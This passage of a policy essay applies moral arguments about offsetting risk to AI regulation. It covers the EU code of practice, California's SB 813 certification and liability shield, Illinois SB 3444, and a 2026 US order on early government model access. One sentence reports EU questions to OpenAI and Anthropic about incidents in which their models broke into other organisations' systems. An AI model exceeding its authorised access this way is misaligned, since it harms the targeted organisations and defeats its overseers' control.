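In an example from Barry and Cullity, retold in Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), your neighbour Ned is about to go boating, which would pollute the river. You pay him to stay at home and then go boating yourself. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity think you can't take credit for preventing Ned's pollution while causing the same amount yourself. They also rule out credit for anything you already owed. If the town has paid you to clean the river, you can't count the cleaning as an offset for your boat trip.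 In the same way, a developer could not offset a new risk with safety tests that the law already required.

Berkey thinks a complete ban on credit for stopping others goes too far. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and you and Ned would each add 100. Removing 100 units costs $100, but Ned will stay at home if you pay him $50.

| What you do before boating | Cost | Toxin left in the river |
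|---|---|---|
| Remove 100 units | $100 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned to stay at home | $50 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned and remove 50 units | $100 | 1,050 |

Barry and Cullity's rule allows only the first option, although the third would make the people downstream safer. Berkey instead says you must offset in whatever way protects people most, and spend at least as much as it would cost to remove your own pollution, so that other people's bad behaviour doesn't make your offset cheaper.

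For the same reason, Berkey thinks people who buy carbon offsets should pay what an offset would cost if everyone bought one, instead of today's price, which is low partly because most polluters don't pay. Dickens's formula comes close to that price because it spreads the cost of cancelling all the harm across all the developers' spending. If early donations fund the cheapest ways to reduce risk, someone who pays this price while few others do will remove more risk than their subscription adds.

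Berkey's principle also applies to AI developers, who often argue that a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped. A developer that argues this is claiming credit for keeping the rival out, usually without having done so. Berkey does allow that another person's bad intentions can justify an otherwise wrongful act, such as using force to protect a stranger from a murderer. But the stranger's safety justifies the force, not any benefit to the rescuer. A developer that relies on this argument would therefore have to show that its presence makes the public safer, not just that someone else would have earned the money.

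## Voluntary compliance in exchange for lighter legal duties

A safe harbour is a rule that relieves a company of a legal duty if it does something voluntary, such as passing an audit. Outsiders can read what the company gives and receives, whereas the exchange is usually hidden when a donor or company treats a good deed as permission to do harm. They therefore know where to look for displacement of real risk reduction, though they still have to estimate its size.

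The EU's code of practice offers AI companies a mild version of this exchange, and California considered a much more extreme one. In June 2026, the US government asked companies through an executive order for early access to their models and gave them no legal relief in return.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice that the European Commission issued in July 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of the most advanced models.

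Some of the safety promises are quite general. Under Commitment 8, for example, a company must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities, the requirement it identifies as most in need of clarification.

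In return, companies that sign get easier supervision. The European Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the code, which should give them more predictability and less paperwork. Its *General FAQ* adds that signatories benefit from "increased trust", while other companies have to show compliance by other means. So signing changes how a company proves that it has met its duties, but the duties stay the same.

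The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, so adverse selection matters less here than it did for the White House commitments.

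### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 providers received them. Some questions dealt with safety. Others dealt with copyright and transparency and went especially to companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summaries of their training data. Cooperation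 seems to have brought some companies lighter scrutiny, although failing to publish a required summary would prompt questions even if a company cooperated.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but the AI Office still sent both companies questions about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to back full enforcement. The enforcement reported so far has been limited to questions, with no fines.

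The code could displace the Commission's own scrutiny. If the code demands as much as the Act, and officials check that companies do what they promised, *s* is close to zero. *s* rises if officials only check documents when they would otherwise have examined a model. An official can confirm that a company has put someone in charge of risk oversight without learning whether that person could stop a release. Certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness. If the official misses a danger, the people harmed by the model bear the loss, though the Commission can still fine the company.

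The best argument for the code is that the EU has few inspectors. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, little more than one for each provider that received a request (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). If the code makes cooperative companies easier to supervise, and the unit spends the time it saves on a reckless one, the code could remove more risk than it displaces.

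### A certificate that would have blocked lawsuits

California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have weakened the duty itself. People and companies in California normally have to pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Under the bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers, each with its own plan for assessing AI models and products. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that if a product was certified when it injured someone, anyone suing over the injury would have had to show intentional misconduct to win damages.

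The bill's sponsor was Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations and hoped to become one of the certifiers. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to regulate and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom compares its model to the private body that sets American accounting standards.

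Supporters could also argue that the protection gave companies a reason to accept an audit that no law required. California still had no law requiring independent audits of AI in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). But companies already had a duty to take reasonable care, and the certificate would have removed most of that duty's force.

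The Senate committee illustrated the problem with a fleet of self-driving cars that run on certified software. The operator notices serious safety faults but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the operator or the software developer liable. The exception for intentional misconduct also gave operators a reason not to look for faults, because an operator that found one and kept running its cars might lose its protection.

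The committee also worried about a race to the bottom. Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and under the bill a bad one risked nothing worse than losing its approval. Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified. With so few certifiers, competition might be weaker, but the attorney general would also find it harder to remove any of them, since the bill required at least one certifier.

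### From immunity to evidence

Legislators weakened the protection in stages.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit | What the injured person needed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Blocked claims for injury and property damage | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Courts presumed that the developer had taken due care | Evidence that persuaded the court otherwise |
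| January 2026 | No protection listed | The usual proof |
| Signed in September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | The usual proof |

The second version used a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true until someone produces good enough evidence against it. It also protected only developers, so the operator of the self-driving cars would have been liable again. An injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption would probably have made little difference to people with strong evidence and the most difference to people who could not find out what the developer had done.

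The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with changes, including to the type of legal protection. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors as independent verification organisations, but no company has to hire one.

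The final law comes close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, asked for in 2025. They argued that a company could already tell a court it had followed good standards, and that the court could decide whether they were good enough.

### What immunity would have displaced

To see why the wording matters, suppose a company can spend $500,000 on a precaution that reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 1% to 0.4%. This reduces the expected harm by $600,000, so the precaution is worth buying if the company has to pay for all the harm.

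Now suppose that a certificate requires a test costing very little, which lowers the expected harm by a further $200,000.

| Legal effect of the certificate | Does the company still buy the precaution? | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Yes | −$200,000 |
| A presumption that defeats one valid claim in ten | Yes, because it still saves the company $540,000 | −$200,000 |
| A presumption that defeats one valid claim in five | No, because it saves the company only $480,000 | +$400,000 |
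| Immunity | No, because it saves the company nothing | +$400,000 |

The test provides its full stated benefit in every row, so *a* is 1. In the last two rows, the company gives up a precaution worth three times as much as the test, so *s* is 3. A presumption can therefore do no damage to safety, or as much as immunity does, depending on how many valid claims it defeats. It also hurts the people whose claims it defeats, even when the company keeps the precaution.

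The example overstates how well lawsuits prevent accidents. A victim may be unable to show which of several companies caused the harm, and a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. Where the threat of a lawsuit prevents few accidents, immunity removes little protection and a good certificate could easily be an improvement, though legislators would still have to be confident that the certificate was good.

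### Illinois and a signature that counts twice

OpenAI backed a similar exchange in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, known as SB 3444, covers disasters in which an AI model helps to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. Under the bill, a developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

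The protection would apply only to the most severe harms. A developer that carelessly helped someone build a chemical weapon could still face claims if the weapon injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100.

Under SB 3444, a developer with a suitable protocol would also count as having met the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or if it gave a US federal agency access to its models on certain terms. Agreeing to the EU requirements could therefore have brought a company both easier supervision in the EU and protection from lawsuits in Illinois. Read literally, the bill treated the agreement itself as compliance, whether or not the company kept it.

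OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports the law professor Gabriel Weil's objection that the bill gave near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement, and points out that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan. However, a developer that relied on its own protocol and broke it before release would have lost its protection, which is a kind of penalty.

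The Illinois senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an outside audit every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as enacted. The proposed voluntary exchange evidently did not prevent a mandatory rule in the same state.

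Other states are considering the verification model. An Ohio bill would combine licensed verifiers with a rebuttable presumption against liability, according to an analysis from the Ohio Legislature. A Minnesota bill would also license verifiers. Virginia has only ordered a study, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require licensed organisations to check large developers' compliance every six months. According to Airia, a software vendor, it would also override state rules for developers for three years. The checks would be mandatory, but the public would still be trading one protection for another. That trade would raise risk if the federal audits prevented less harm than the state rules they replaced.

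### Early access for the US government

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 contains no exchange of legal duties. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works like this:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".
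3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Early access could reduce risk if, for example, a power company uses the model to fix its software before criminals get something similar. The framework does less about other dangers. Its definition of a covered model would exclude one that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking.

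The executive order does not exempt participating companies from any legal duty. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* lists a say in choosing the trusted partners as one advantage of taking part. If the government's tests miss something that leads to an attack, the victims bear the loss, but the order does not take away any claim they have against the developer.

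The order could still have displaced something stronger. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If companies would have accepted 90 days, the final version allows as much as 60 fewer days of testing than it could have. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

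That sentence did not stop the government from using other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both events and treats the result as de facto licensing.

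A voluntary scheme therefore need not displace state power. Officials were still designing the framework during the June events, so those events don't test the finished version. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, and the June events help explain why. A company that has seen a competitor lose two models for nearly three weeks has a good reason to cooperate.

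### Rules that limit displacement

The easiest way to limit displacement is to keep the duty and treat the voluntary measure only as evidence, as the EU and the final version of SB 813 do. A rebuttable presumption gives the measure more legal weight but still lets a court examine the facts behind the certificate. Restricting the presumption to developers also helps, because the companies that use a product are often the first to see it fail.

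Revocation can come too late to remove a developer's legal protection. Under the original SB 813, the attorney general could remove a certifier after a certified model caused significant harm. But a developer's protection in a lawsuit depended on whether the product had a certificate at the time of the injury. Three advocacy groups pointed out that the developer would have stayed protected even if its certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate. A better rule would cancel the protection from the date the company first hid or ignored a danger.

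Certifiers also need a reason to be strict. The signed law forbids payment that depends on the verifier's result, but companies would still choose and pay their own verifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Making careless certifiers share the cost of an injury would have been a more direct incentive, but no version of SB 813 did this.

These safeguards make the reward smaller, so it attracts fewer companies. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the January 2026 version of SB 813 lacked clear incentives. A company might still want a certificate to reassure customers or win government contracts, but a careless one may decide it doesn't need one. In that case, both *s* and *a* are close to zero.

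A mandatory audit avoids this trade-off because the state doesn't have to reward companies for obeying the law. It also weakens the case for rewards in other states. Once Illinois requires a large developer to have a yearly audit, Ohio would gain little by protecting the same company from lawsuits in exchange for a similar audit. People in Ohio would give up some of their legal rights for an audit that would have happened anyway.
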